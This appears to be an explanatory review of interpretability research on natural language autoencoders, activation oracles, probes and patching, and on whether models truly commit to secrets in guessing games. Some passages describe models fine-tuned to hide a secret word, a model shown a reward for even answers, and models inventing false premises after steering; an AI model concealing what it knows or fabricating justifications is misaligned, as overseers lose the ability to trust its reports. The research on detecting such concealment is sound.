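NLAs invent details even though they never receive a question that could prompt them to supply a colour. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often they do this. They gave a judge, the language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each description and the text that the target had read up to that point. The judge split the description into claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. To mark a claim as supported or contradicted, it had to quote the passage it relied on.

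In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted, and these claims took up more than half of the text. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as somebody's real name, but the names it contained were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Yet a reader with only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. This may be because false claims can still carry information. Two of the three invented surnames, for instance, end in "ell", like the real one.

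Lek and colleagues also trained their own NLAs on three models. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative, but they also scored higher on an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in their own models was high but roughly flat. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Training should therefore discourage false claims, but the pressure is apparently too weak.

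An activation can be easy to identify from a poor description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method. His descriptions picked out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the activations better than the descriptions did.

The remedy that Lek and colleagues tried starts from a weakness in the reward. Suppose an activation H has length 1 and is equally likely to point east, west, north or south. A description that correctly places it on the east–west line rules out half the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to commit to a single direction u, and its lowest average error depends only on the mean μ of the activations that fit the description:

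min over u of the average of ‖H − u‖² = 2 − 2‖μ‖

East and west cancel out, so μ is zero and the error is 2, the same as with no description. The verbaliser therefore gets no reward for a true statement that leaves more than one possibility open. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy is about midway between east and north, knowing that north is impossible now helps. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information, with a smaller increase in unsupported claims and fewer defects in the writing. Lek and colleagues concede that this reward, too, favours predicting the activation over agreeing with the text.

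The judge compares claims with the text, but a state can contain details that the text does not, so their rates do not measure how often a description is wrong about the state. If the target had represented the ball as red while reading about it, an accurate report of red would count as unsupported. This can hardly explain the three different real names given for one singer, but it does mean that no one knows what share of the unsupported claims the verbaliser made up.

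### An oracle that misses its own subject

A verbaliser can also fail to report information that is present in an activation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether an oracle improves when it is trained on activations from the model under suspicion. They used five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", to make 20 Taboo models from Qwen3-8B, and trained an oracle on each model.

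For Taboo models that gave hints freely and had trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on a Taboo model with a different secret named it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on one with the same secret only 35 per cent. Training on any Taboo model accounts for 23 points of the drop, and the remaining 36 are specific to the word. A likely reason for the latter is that a word present in every training activation never helps distinguish one correct answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it. For models trained to refuse all requests for the secret, every oracle did poorly and the differences were smaller.

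To call this a blind spot, Bersia and Gaintseva had to show that the activations contained the word. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- Linear probes identified the word almost perfectly. But activations from the same fine-tuned models occurred in both the training and test data, and each model had only one secret. A probe could succeed by recognising the model, as Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge.
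- They subtracted the original model's average activation from the Taboo model's and applied the readout to the difference. The secret word ranked high when the model was giving hints. When strict models refused or talked about something else, it was sometimes barely above a shuffled baseline.
- The oracle trained on the original model could name the word from the same activations.

The last of these is the most convincing, because it holds the activations fixed and changes only the model reading them. When a model is hinting at "leaf", an oracle could guess the word from the hint, but recovery also remained strong when the models that hinted freely produced controlled text that gave little away. Probes on the specialist oracles could still detect the word inside them, and its signal weakened only in the later layers, before the output. In those cases, the specialist failed to report an answer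 that was present, and a researcher who trusted it would have missed that answer.

### What verbalisers find that other tools miss

The secret-word results are the strongest part of the case for verbalisers. The word is not in the prompt, and an oracle trained on the original model has no other information about which word a particular copy hides. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, recovered the word for most of their Taboo models by giving an NLA the difference between the concealing model's activation and the original's. The subtraction should remove much of what the two activations share, including information about the text. Jakkli and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, weakly steered a target model's activations towards "pirate", and the oracle detected this before another language model could detect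 any change in the target's writing.

Verbalisers can also reveal things nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. NLA descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose replies were still in the original language. A probe would have helped only someone who already suspected this.

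If the question is known and there are enough labels, simple probes usually still outperform oracles. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on a set of narrow tasks, but could not make them outperform linear probes. They also found that the scoring caused some failures. On one test for flattery of the user, an oracle answered "No" so often that its accuracy was 50 per cent, but the margin between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. Qwen3-0.6B, which gave 1,703 identical answers, had the same problem.

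### Has anyone taught one to answer "not represented"?

None of the three training recipes includes "not represented" as a correct answer. Karvonen and colleagues write that their oracle "is not trained to express uncertainty" and often answers when its confidence is low. Jakkli and colleagues added an instruction to say "not sure" if the target was not uncertain about anything. The oracle often answered that the target was uncertain about its calculations, which fits almost any maths problem.

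Other researchers estimate an oracle's confidence without relying on its own report. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This discarded four-fifths of the cases but raised accuracy from 47 to 94 per cent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five measures of confidence on four oracles. Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. For a model that concealed the word "blue", one oracle gave 100 per cent for both a right and a wrong answer. Agreement over 20 samples was 75 per cent for the right answer and 10 per cent for the wrong one. The measure that best separated right answers from wrong ones scored each of 20 candidate words directly.

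But all of these targets had a secret word, so low confidence meant that the oracle had probably named the wrong one. Torrielli and colleagues rightly counted an empty reply as a mistake. A test for "not represented" would also need to include ordinary models that have no secret word.

Agreement could also mislead in the case of the ball. A verbaliser that expects balls to be red may answer "red" 20 times out of 20 when the state contains no colour. If its answers vary, they may reflect weighted alternatives in the state or only its own uncertainty. A better measure would subtract what the verbaliser expects anyway:

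log P(red | activation, question) − log P(red | activation from a similar story about another object, question)

If the result is near zero, the activation has added nothing to what the verbaliser would predict about colour without it. Lek and colleagues use a similar ratio for NLAs, which compares a description of "Alice lent Bob a book" with one of "Bob lent Alice a book", so that the score counts only information that distinguishes the two.

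Another approach, proposed in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), is to have the verbaliser write a general description of the activation before it sees any question. The paper also trains the verbaliser on preferences between outputs to reduce invented content. Withholding the question prevents a question about colour from prompting the verbaliser to name a colour, but a verbaliser can still invent details unprompted, as the NLAs do.

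An NLA can at least describe a choice as open. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt revealed a reward for even ones. The descriptions presented the model as still weighing odd against even. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description and added the resulting change to the model's activations, the model gave odd answers more often. That supports the descriptions' account of the reward, but the edit did not test whether the choice was still open.

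To train a verbaliser to recognise an open question, researchers would need activations known to lack the answer. Stories that omit the ball's colour are not enough, because the target may have filled one in while reading. An activation can't contain the result of a coin tossed after it was saved, but a verbaliser trained on such examples might learn only to say that questions about coins are open.

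## Is the answer worked out before the question arrives, or only after?

A model that reads the story about the ball and then answers "red" to a question about its colour may have worked out the colour before or after the question arrived. Because the question comes after the story, it cannot change the activations at the story's positions. If those activations encode a colour, the model worked it out without being asked. If the colour first appears at the question's positions, the model probably worked it out in response to the question, although a probe may have missed it in the story.

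The argument fails if anything before the story reveals what the question will be. An instruction to look out for colours, or a few worked examples that end in questions about colour, can affect every activation in the story. Many experiments put instructions or examples like these before the story.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Researchers can check a probe's result with activation patching, which changes some activations and measures the effect on the answer. Suppose one version of the story compares the ball to a ripe tomato, another compares it to a lemon, and both end with the same question about its colour. The researcher runs the model on the lemon version and saves the activations at one layer for a chosen set of positions. The researcher then runs the model on the tomato version, replaces the activations at the same layer and positions with the saved ones, and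 runs the later layers as usual. If the answer changes from red to yellow, the saved activations carried the information that changed it. Repeating this for other layers and positions shows where that information is at each layer.

A successful patch at the text positions would not show whether the activations there encoded "yellow" or only "lemon", because the model could work out the colour from either at the question positions. A failed patch is also ambiguous. If information from the story reaches the question positions at layer 12, replacing the story's activations at layer 20 is too late to change the answer. A patch at the question positions transfers all the information they have received from the story by that layer, so its success does not show that the model computed the answer there.

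### Preparing for later words

Training rewards a model for predicting the next word, so it may seem odd that it would compute anything for a question that might never come. But later positions can read earlier activations, so training also rewards work that pays off later. Write ℓⱼ for the penalty on the prediction at position j, and θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position i. Training adjusts the weights according to this sum:

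Σ over i of [ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σ over j > i of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ ]

The term ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ improves the prediction at position i. The terms ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ with j > i strengthen computation at position i that helps with later predictions.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two reasons an activation might help predict later words. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is of no use for the next word because it may be useful later. In breadcrumbs, whatever helps predict the next word also happens to help later. To separate the two, they used myopic training, which ignores how the computation at one position affects predictions at later positions and so never rewards pre-caching.

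"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" describes an artificial task that called for pre-caching, which means computing something before it is needed. At each position the model received a random number x and usually had to return it, but occasionally it had to return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A model does best on this task if it works out each sine as soon as the number arrives. Linear probes, which could not have calculated the sines themselves, showed that an ordinarily trained model did this. In the most extreme version, the sum was due at only one position in a hundred, so about nine sines in ten were never needed. The ordinary model still had an error of only 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a "myopic" model, whose training gave it no incentive to prepare for later positions, and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

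On ordinary text, by contrast, myopic training only slightly worsened the performance of small models such as GPT-2, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation, but pre-caching became more important in larger models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. More recent work on Gemma 2 also supports breadcrumbs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that a linear map, trained to predict words up to five tokens further ahead from a single activation, relied less on pre-cached features than on features directly useful for predicting the next word. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, whose models kept information about paths they did not take, found that the information in the state before the first output mostly concerned the next few tokens when the text came from an artificial grammar, but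 extended much further ahead in path-finding.

An answer that a model works out as a by-product of prediction is still one that nobody asked for. If breadcrumbs are the main source of such answers, a model should work out a detail while reading mainly when it bears on the words likely to come next. It might work out the colour of a ball that looks like a ripe tomato, but it is less likely to work out the colour of the other ball, which is still in its box.

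### One step, but not two

Arithmetic offers a cleaner example of models doing work they weren't asked to do. In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) gave models short lists of equations followed by a query, such as A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5, A = ? The models wrote out their working before they answered. Kudo and colleagues trained a linear probe for each variable at every layer and position.

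In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes recovered the value of C with 99 per cent accuracy before the model had written anything, and their accuracy passed 90 per cent while the model was still reading the equation for C. The query came later, and its answer did not depend on C. Because the equations contained both plus and minus signs, a linear probe could not easily have computed the results from the separate digits.

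Solved examples came before each problem and showed that the task was arithmetic. When all the examples had the same form as the problem, the model could also have used them to predict that the query would be about A. Kudo and colleagues then used 50 varied examples, which should have made the query harder to predict, and got the same result for C.

The models computed little beyond a single step before answering. Given A = 2 + 3 followed by B = 1 + A, Qwen2.5-7B had enough information to work out B as soon as it had read the second equation. But no probe could read B with more than 52 per cent accuracy until the model started writing, so the model apparently had not computed B before then, even after reading the query for it.

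### Boxes that nobody keeps track of

Stories in which things change are a harder test, because being ready for any question means keeping track of the whole scene. Probes have found evidence of such tracking in older models. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that a beaker's current contents could be read from the activations at the words that first described it. But the experiments used the encoders of BART and T5, which read in both directions, so those activations could reflect what happened to the beaker later in the text. A model that reads from left to right has to store the update at a later position or work it out when the question arrives.

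Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* with texts about seven boxes. Each text says what each box contains, describes objects being added, removed or moved between boxes, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". The researchers trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's internal states at the final "the" to identify which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30 per cent of the time, where chance was about 12 per cent. Other probes only had to tell whether an object was in the box just named, and they were right close to 90 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent.

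The model had therefore gathered the contents of Box 1 but not of the other six. Tang and colleagues used linear probes to look for an up-to-date record of each box at the sentence that last changed it, which a left-to-right model might keep, but found none. The model also did not replay the changes in order once the box was named, since the box's earlier contents were not readable at earlier layers than its final contents. It seems to collect the relevant objects from the whole text at once.

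This shortcut leads to errors. When the text says that someone removes an object from a box, the model attaches a tag that makes the object a less likely answer for every box, not just the one it came from. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of mistake from this tag, confirmed them, and corrected some by cancelling it. The contents of the other boxes follow from the text, as did the ant's final position, which no linear probe could find after a long path. A more capable reader might recover the contents from the activations, but the errors suggest that the model does not keep a reliable record of them.

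### Looking things up

What the text positions contain instead is clearest in work on stories about what people believe. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct with stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. A question then asks what one of them believes a container holds. The model answers in several steps:

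- By around layers 20 to 34, the activations at each name and each container encode whether it came first or second in the story. Prakash and colleagues call these markers ordering IDs.
- Around layers 33 to 38, copies of the markers for Carla and her container are at the word "coffee", together with a marker that coffee is the second drink.
- When the question mentions Carla and her container, their markers travel to the last position of the prompt. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and brings back the marker for "second drink".
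- Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. It is like looking up a book's shelf number in a library catalogue and then fetching the book.

They tested the account by patching. The answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink. In another story, they reversed the order of the characters and containers and changed the drinks, so that the answer to the same question was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the last position of this story into the original run. From layer 56 onwards, the answer became "tea", as one would expect if the word itself had already reached that position. Between layers 34 and 52, it became "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the answer to neither. At those layers, the patch had transferred only the marker for "first drink".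 This kind of design can show what form the information takes, which the patch with the tomato and the lemon cannot.

Before the question arrives, the model records which drink goes with which person and container. It selects the relevant drink only afterwards, and it leaves some inferences until then too. If the text adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model puts another marker at that sentence. From the question and answer positions, it looks up this marker between layers 24 and 31 to work out what Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this approach is efficient because many different questions could follow a story.

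Each experiment used 80 stories that followed simple templates, all of which the model answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in two other models and on a second dataset. They also cite earlier work in which simple probes decoded characters' beliefs. That result is compatible with theirs, because a probe can combine markers that the model has not yet combined.

### Two readings of the same words

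Even when a model has worked something out while reading, it may not use it to answer a question. "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. Linguists call these garden-path sentences because they lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used sparse autoencoder features to study how small models interpret them.

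In Pythia 70M, features marking "the bill" as an object and features marking it as a subject were active at once. Probes for sentence structure also gave both readings a moderate probability. When Hanna and Mueller switched off the object features and strengthened the subject features and those for where a clause ends, the model changed its preferred continuation. The state therefore held weighted alternatives that affected the next word, even though no one had asked about the sentence's structure.

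Hanna and Mueller then completed the sentences and asked questions about them, such as whether the boy fed the chicken in "The boy fed the chicken smiled". The correct answer is no, because somebody fed the chicken to him. Pythia 70M answered at chance, so they continued with the larger Gemma 2 2B, which got 83 per cent of the questions right for one type of sentence and 71 per cent for the other. They compared the features that mattered for these answers with those that had mattered for predicting the next word. The overlap was zero for one type and 0.2 per cent for the other. Many of the features behind the answers simply favoured "yes" or "no" and had nothing to do with grammar.

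A low overlap is partly expected, because choosing between "yes" and "no" is a different task from choosing between a comma and "was", and because the lists of features were incomplete. The better evidence is that strengthening or removing the grammatical features barely changed Gemma's accuracy. Gemma appears to have computed its answers mostly anew instead of using the structure it had worked out earlier. If so, a researcher who finds an answer at the text positions cannot assume that the model's later reply is based on it, and a wrong reply does not show that the earlier state was wrong.

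### When answers and states disagree

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared models' internal states with their answers in six families of open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each family had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a version turned into an assistant by post-training. Laubrock asked the models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 passages from newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters.

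To measure how well a probe or a model's answers separated the two kinds of text, Laubrock converted the AUC into a measure called d′:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts a share into the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. A d′ of 0 is chance, and a negative d′ means that human texts tend to get higher scores for "AI" than AI texts do. Laubrock calculated the d′ of the answers from the margin between "AI" and "human" rather than from the answer words.

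The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper passages and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. Most of the answers scored close to chance or below it. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper passages, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24. A bias towards one answer could not cause a below-chance score, because it would shift the margin equally for every text.

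Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). If the answers started at chance, a drop of that size would lower the AUC from 0.50 to a little over 0.40. The average fell in all six families, though only slightly in two. With three different wordings of the prompt, the mean drop was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse with all three wordings.

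Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the activations may have encoded only the text's style, from which the probes learned to infer its author. The gap between probes and answers therefore does not show that the models had computed an answer that they did not output.

### Exchanging text and question

Laubrock then patched activations between two versions of the same model reading the same prompt: the base model and the model after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In Apertus 1.5, fine-tuning had lowered d′ on the textbook summaries from 0.43 to −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, replacing the base model's activations for the text with the fine-tuned version's left d′ at 0.43. Replacing its activations at the positions after the text, which contain the question and a cue to answer, lowered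 d′ to −0.42. In the opposite direction, patching in the base model's activations after the text raised the fine-tuned version's d′ to 0.41, while patching in those for the text did not raise it. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern at this depth.

In Apertus, the text activations transferred between 22 and 64 per cent of the difference at several layers up to layer 12, but in OLMo 2 they transferred none of it at any layer. In both models, the activations after the text carried the change from layer 14 onwards. The instruction before the text already mentioned humans and AI, so it may have prompted even the effect at Apertus's text positions.

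Patching between versions of a model shows where they differ, which may not be where they form the judgement. If both versions assessed authorship the same way while reading, exchanging their text activations would still change nothing. Laubrock can conclude only that fine-tuning mostly changed how the model used the text at the later positions.

In the second task, the models had to say whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and here post-training improved their answers. A probe could separate true statements from false ones perfectly in all six base models, even where the model's own answers were poor. Fine-tuning raised the d′ of OLMo 2's answers from 0.80 to 3.36, and that of Apertus's answers from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible value. These probes used the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt, after the question, so their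 perfect scores do not show that the models had judged the statements while reading them.

In the usual prompt for this task, the question even came before the statement. Laubrock therefore ran a version with the statement first, in which nothing at the text positions could depend on the question. The two models again differed:

| Activations from the fine-tuned version, given to the base model | OLMo 2 | Apertus 1.5 |
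|---|---|---|
| At the statement | Transferred 75 per cent of the improvement at layer 12 | No improvement at any layer |
| After the statement | Transferred all of it from layer 16 | Transferred all of it from layer 12 |

Fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement before any question arrives, and the base model's later layers could use the new encoding. In Apertus, the improvement arose only after the question. Two models of similar size can therefore make the same gain on the same task at different points in the prompt, so a result about one model's text positions may not hold for another. It is still unclear whether OLMo 2's new encoding contains a verdict of "true" or "false" or only a clearer record of the negation, since either could produce the OLMo 2 result.

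Laubrock tested two Gemma 3 models only with the question first, and their results fell between these cases. The statement's activations transferred at most 19 per cent of the improvement in the smaller model and 45 per cent in the larger one. These figures are less reliable because the base versions of both models rarely gave either of the two answer words.

Laubrock also tested whether training could determine how a model turns its state into an answer. When fine-tuning included about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts, OLMo 2's d′ for authorship rose to 2.18 on the newspaper passages and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. With random labels, the scores were −0.06, 0.03 and −0.21. Probe results at the text positions changed little. The chat score was negative because some signs of AI writing in news are signs of human writing in chats. A probe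 trained on news in the base model also separated the chats the wrong way round, and its scores for individual chats correlated with the fine-tuned model's answers (rank correlation 0.68). The model's answers had come to depend on information already in the state, even where that information was misleading.

### Decided before writing, but not before asking

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on the activation at the last position before the reasoning starts. On most tasks, the probes predicted the model's final answer with an AUC above 0.9. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the answer flipped in more than half of cases, far more often than with comparison directions. If the new answer was wrong, the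 model sometimes invented false premises for it and sometimes stated true premises that did not support it. Models trained to forecast events also have their forecasts largely fixed before they write any reasoning.

These results are about whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They aren't evidence that models hold answers to questions nobody has asked, because the model has read the question by the time the probe reads its state, and it could have worked out the whole answer at the question positions. To show that an answer existed earlier, a researcher would have to find it at the text positions, in a prompt where the text comes before the question. Similarly, when a model claims to have chosen a secret number, a probe that finds the number only after the request to reveal it isn't evidence that the model chose it earlier.

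An early answer may not be final. In a problem with A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 4, Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations that carried the value of B with those from a problem in which B had a different value. When the model wrote its own working, its answer matched the new value in all 2,000 tests. When the researchers made the model keep the original working, which contradicted the new value, it gave the original answer every time.

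## When a model says it has chosen a secret, has it chosen one?

A user asks a chatbot to think of a number and keep it secret, and the chatbot replies that it has one in mind. If that is true, its internal state already contains the answer to a question nobody has asked yet. A guessing game gives a model more reason to settle on an answer than the story about the ball gave it to settle on a colour, because every later reply in the game should fit the same secret.

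### Twenty questions

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. They argue that the chatbot, unlike a human player, does not pick an object and stick to it. It makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, and each answer narrows the range of objects that would fit them all. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the argument into a classroom exercise, compares this to a "surprise version" of the game described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which the players do not agree on an object beforehand and their answers gradually produce one.

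Shanahan and colleagues support their argument by pointing out that many chat interfaces let the user regenerate a reply. Suppose the player gives up and asks for the object, and the chatbot names a teapot. The player regenerates the reply and gets an umbrella, which also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues argue that this could not happen if the chatbot had really thought of an object at the start. They describe the remaining objects as being in "superposition", but take no position on whether the model represents any of them internally. They also mention that a chatbot could commit itself by naming the object in a monologue hidden from the user, or by writing it into the visible conversation in encoded form.

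### The same text gives the same state

Regenerating a reply runs the model again on the same text, which produces the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences. The two runs therefore cannot have held different objects before the reveal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". The model always writes its most probable token until the reveal, where it draws one at random. Because of that draw, repeated games may end in different numbers even though they were identical up to the reveal.

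This rules out a separate secret for each game, but the model could still have had the same secret in all of them. Its state might encode a teapot every time, even if the reveal produces an umbrella in one run out of ten. Qwen3-0.6B's answers similarly did not follow the verdicts that probes found in its state. Varied reveals also cannot show whether the state encodes several weighted alternatives or leaves the question unsettled. The model might hold teapot, umbrella and torch with their likelihoods. It might instead hold only what the game has established, for instance that the object is man-made and fits in a cupboard, and generate a suitable object when asked. Both could produce the same mixture of objects.

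If the chatbot names two different objects, at least one of the names is not a report of an earlier choice. Naming the same object twice doesn't prove that it had already chosen one, because a model that always writes its most probable token will repeat itself whether or not it had chosen one. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.

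### Adding up the yeses

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for a test that needs no reveal. A user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to n, the model's acknowledgement follows, and the user asks whether the number is, say, 3. If the model picked a number beforehand and answers honestly, the chance of a "yes" is the chance that it picked 3. It must have picked exactly one number, so the chances for all the numbers add up to 1:

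P(yes | 1) + P(yes | 2) + … + P(yes | n) = 1

Huang and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and the first half of 2025. With n = 10, they asked about each number in 200 separate conversations and added up the shares of "yes" answers. Seven models never answered "yes" and scored 0. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.980, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085, and Llama 3.1 405B scored highest, at 1.195. (The −0.005 reported for o1-Mini must be an error, since a sum of shares cannot be negative.) Huang and colleagues conclude that the models do not commit to a number. On their account, a model estimates how likely a guess is to be right, and it tends to answer "no" because any single guess is probably wrong.

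A score of 1 is weak evidence of a choice, because an agent that ignores the question and says "yes" at random with probability 1/n also has an expected score of n × 1/n = 1. With ten numbers and 200 trials for each, sampling error would typically move that agent's score by about 0.07, so it could easily score 0.980.

GPT-4o's answers were less random, but they raise a different problem, because the shares of yes answers summed to nearly 1 without fitting a stored choice. It said yes to 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials, to 6 in 20 per cent and to 8 in 12.5 per cent. A person who picked a new number before every game could produce such figures. GPT-4o could not have produced them that way if the text before the question was always the same, because its state before the question was then the same too. A stored choice would have been the same number in every trial, and an honest model would have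 said yes to that number every time and never to the others. The sum also depended on the range. It was 2.18 for n = 3, 2.025 for n = 9 and 0.08 for n = 20.

A score of 0 also does not prove that the model made no choice. A model might encode 7 and still answer "no" to every question if its readout is biased strongly enough towards "no". Huang and colleagues counted only answers, so their scores cannot show whether "yes" was more probable for one number than for the rest.

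### Contradictions

In a second game, Huang and colleagues had the model think of an object and asked it up to 250 random comparisons, such as whether the object is heavier than an elephant. A game ended when no object on a list of 60 fit all the answers. GPT-4o-Mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5 per cent of its games without a contradiction.

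Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object, but their own control weakens this explanation. GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 79 per cent of games when they told it the object at every step, and in 72.5 per cent when they also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. A model that is given its object can contradict itself in most long games, so contradictions are weak evidence that a model lacks one. A model without an object could also avoid contradictions by checking each new answer against the earlier ones.

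The third experiment imitates a mind-reading trick. The model is asked to think of four numbers, duplicate them in order, and then move and discard numbers as instructed. Following these steps guarantees that the last remaining number equals one set aside earlier. Most models that answered directly gave matching numbers in fewer than 10 per cent of trials, and the best, Llama 3.1 405B, did so in 26 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, succeeded in all 150 trials.

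DeepSeek-R1 could have succeeded without choosing four numbers at the start, by picking them after the last instruction and working through the whole trick then. Huang and colleagues therefore call the written reasoning a bypass. Some successes may not have required working through the trick at all, because a model that answers 7 to both final questions also passes. About two-thirds of the correct answers from o1-Mini and o4-Mini involved the number 7.

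### Asking for the target after every turn

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tracked a model's supposed secret through a whole game. They gave the model ten numbers or ten entities, indexed from 0 to 9, and told it to secretly select one as the target. A second model then asked yes-or-no questions. After every turn, Luo and colleagues copied the conversation into a side branch and asked the model for the target's index there. This question never appeared in the main conversation, so it could not affect the rest of the game.

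They calculated how often the target changed from one turn to the next:

| Model | Turns with a change, numbers | Turns with a change, entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

Nearly every game included at least one change. The visible answers often gave no sign of this, and a judge model found no contradictions in any of GPT-4o's games.

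Luo and colleagues treat the model's reply in the side branch as its internal belief. Shkolnikov objects that the reply shows what the model favours after reading the question asked there. A change in the reply therefore doesn't show that an earlier belief changed, since the model may never have had one.

The drift is still evidence that the model does not use a stored choice when it names its target. Luo and colleagues had most of the models always write their most probable token, so random draws cannot explain the changes in those models. They also report that the targets kept shifting unless the conversation explicitly included the selected target. Models can therefore name a target that is written in the conversation, which makes it less plausible that they stored a choice and merely reported it unreliably.

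Luo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to keep its probabilities for the ten indices close to those in its first reply, which reduced changes in its reply from 37 to 14 per cent of turns. Consistent replies are harder to interpret than changing ones, because the training rewards them whether the model stores a choice or learns a habit, such as always naming the third item on the list when asked.

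### Hangman in parallel conversations

A better test compares the reveal with other answers from the same point in a game. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), a model hosts a game of Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and the player guesses letters. After four turns, the experimenters split the conversation into branches. In one branch, they ask for the word. In each of five others, they ask whether the word is a particular candidate. All five candidates fit the game so far, and one of them is the revealed word. The model passes if it confirms the revealed word and rejects the other four.

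Plain models passed 2 to 12 per cent of 50 games. An agent that said "yes" to each candidate at random one time in five would pass about 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.8⁴). It would also get a perfect 1 on the sum of its "yes" answers, so the parallel conversations are much harder to pass by luck than the sum test. When they failed, the larger GPT-OSS model often confirmed several words, while the smaller one tended to reject them all.

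When the models could see their own hidden reasoning from earlier turns, 82 to 98 per cent of games passed. A short private note that a separate step rewrote after every turn worked about as well, and 76 to 100 per cent of games passed. Results were less clear in a second task, where the model played a patient with a secret illness. Plain models passed 2 to 26 per cent of those games, and models that could see their hidden reasoning passed 16 to 82 per cent.

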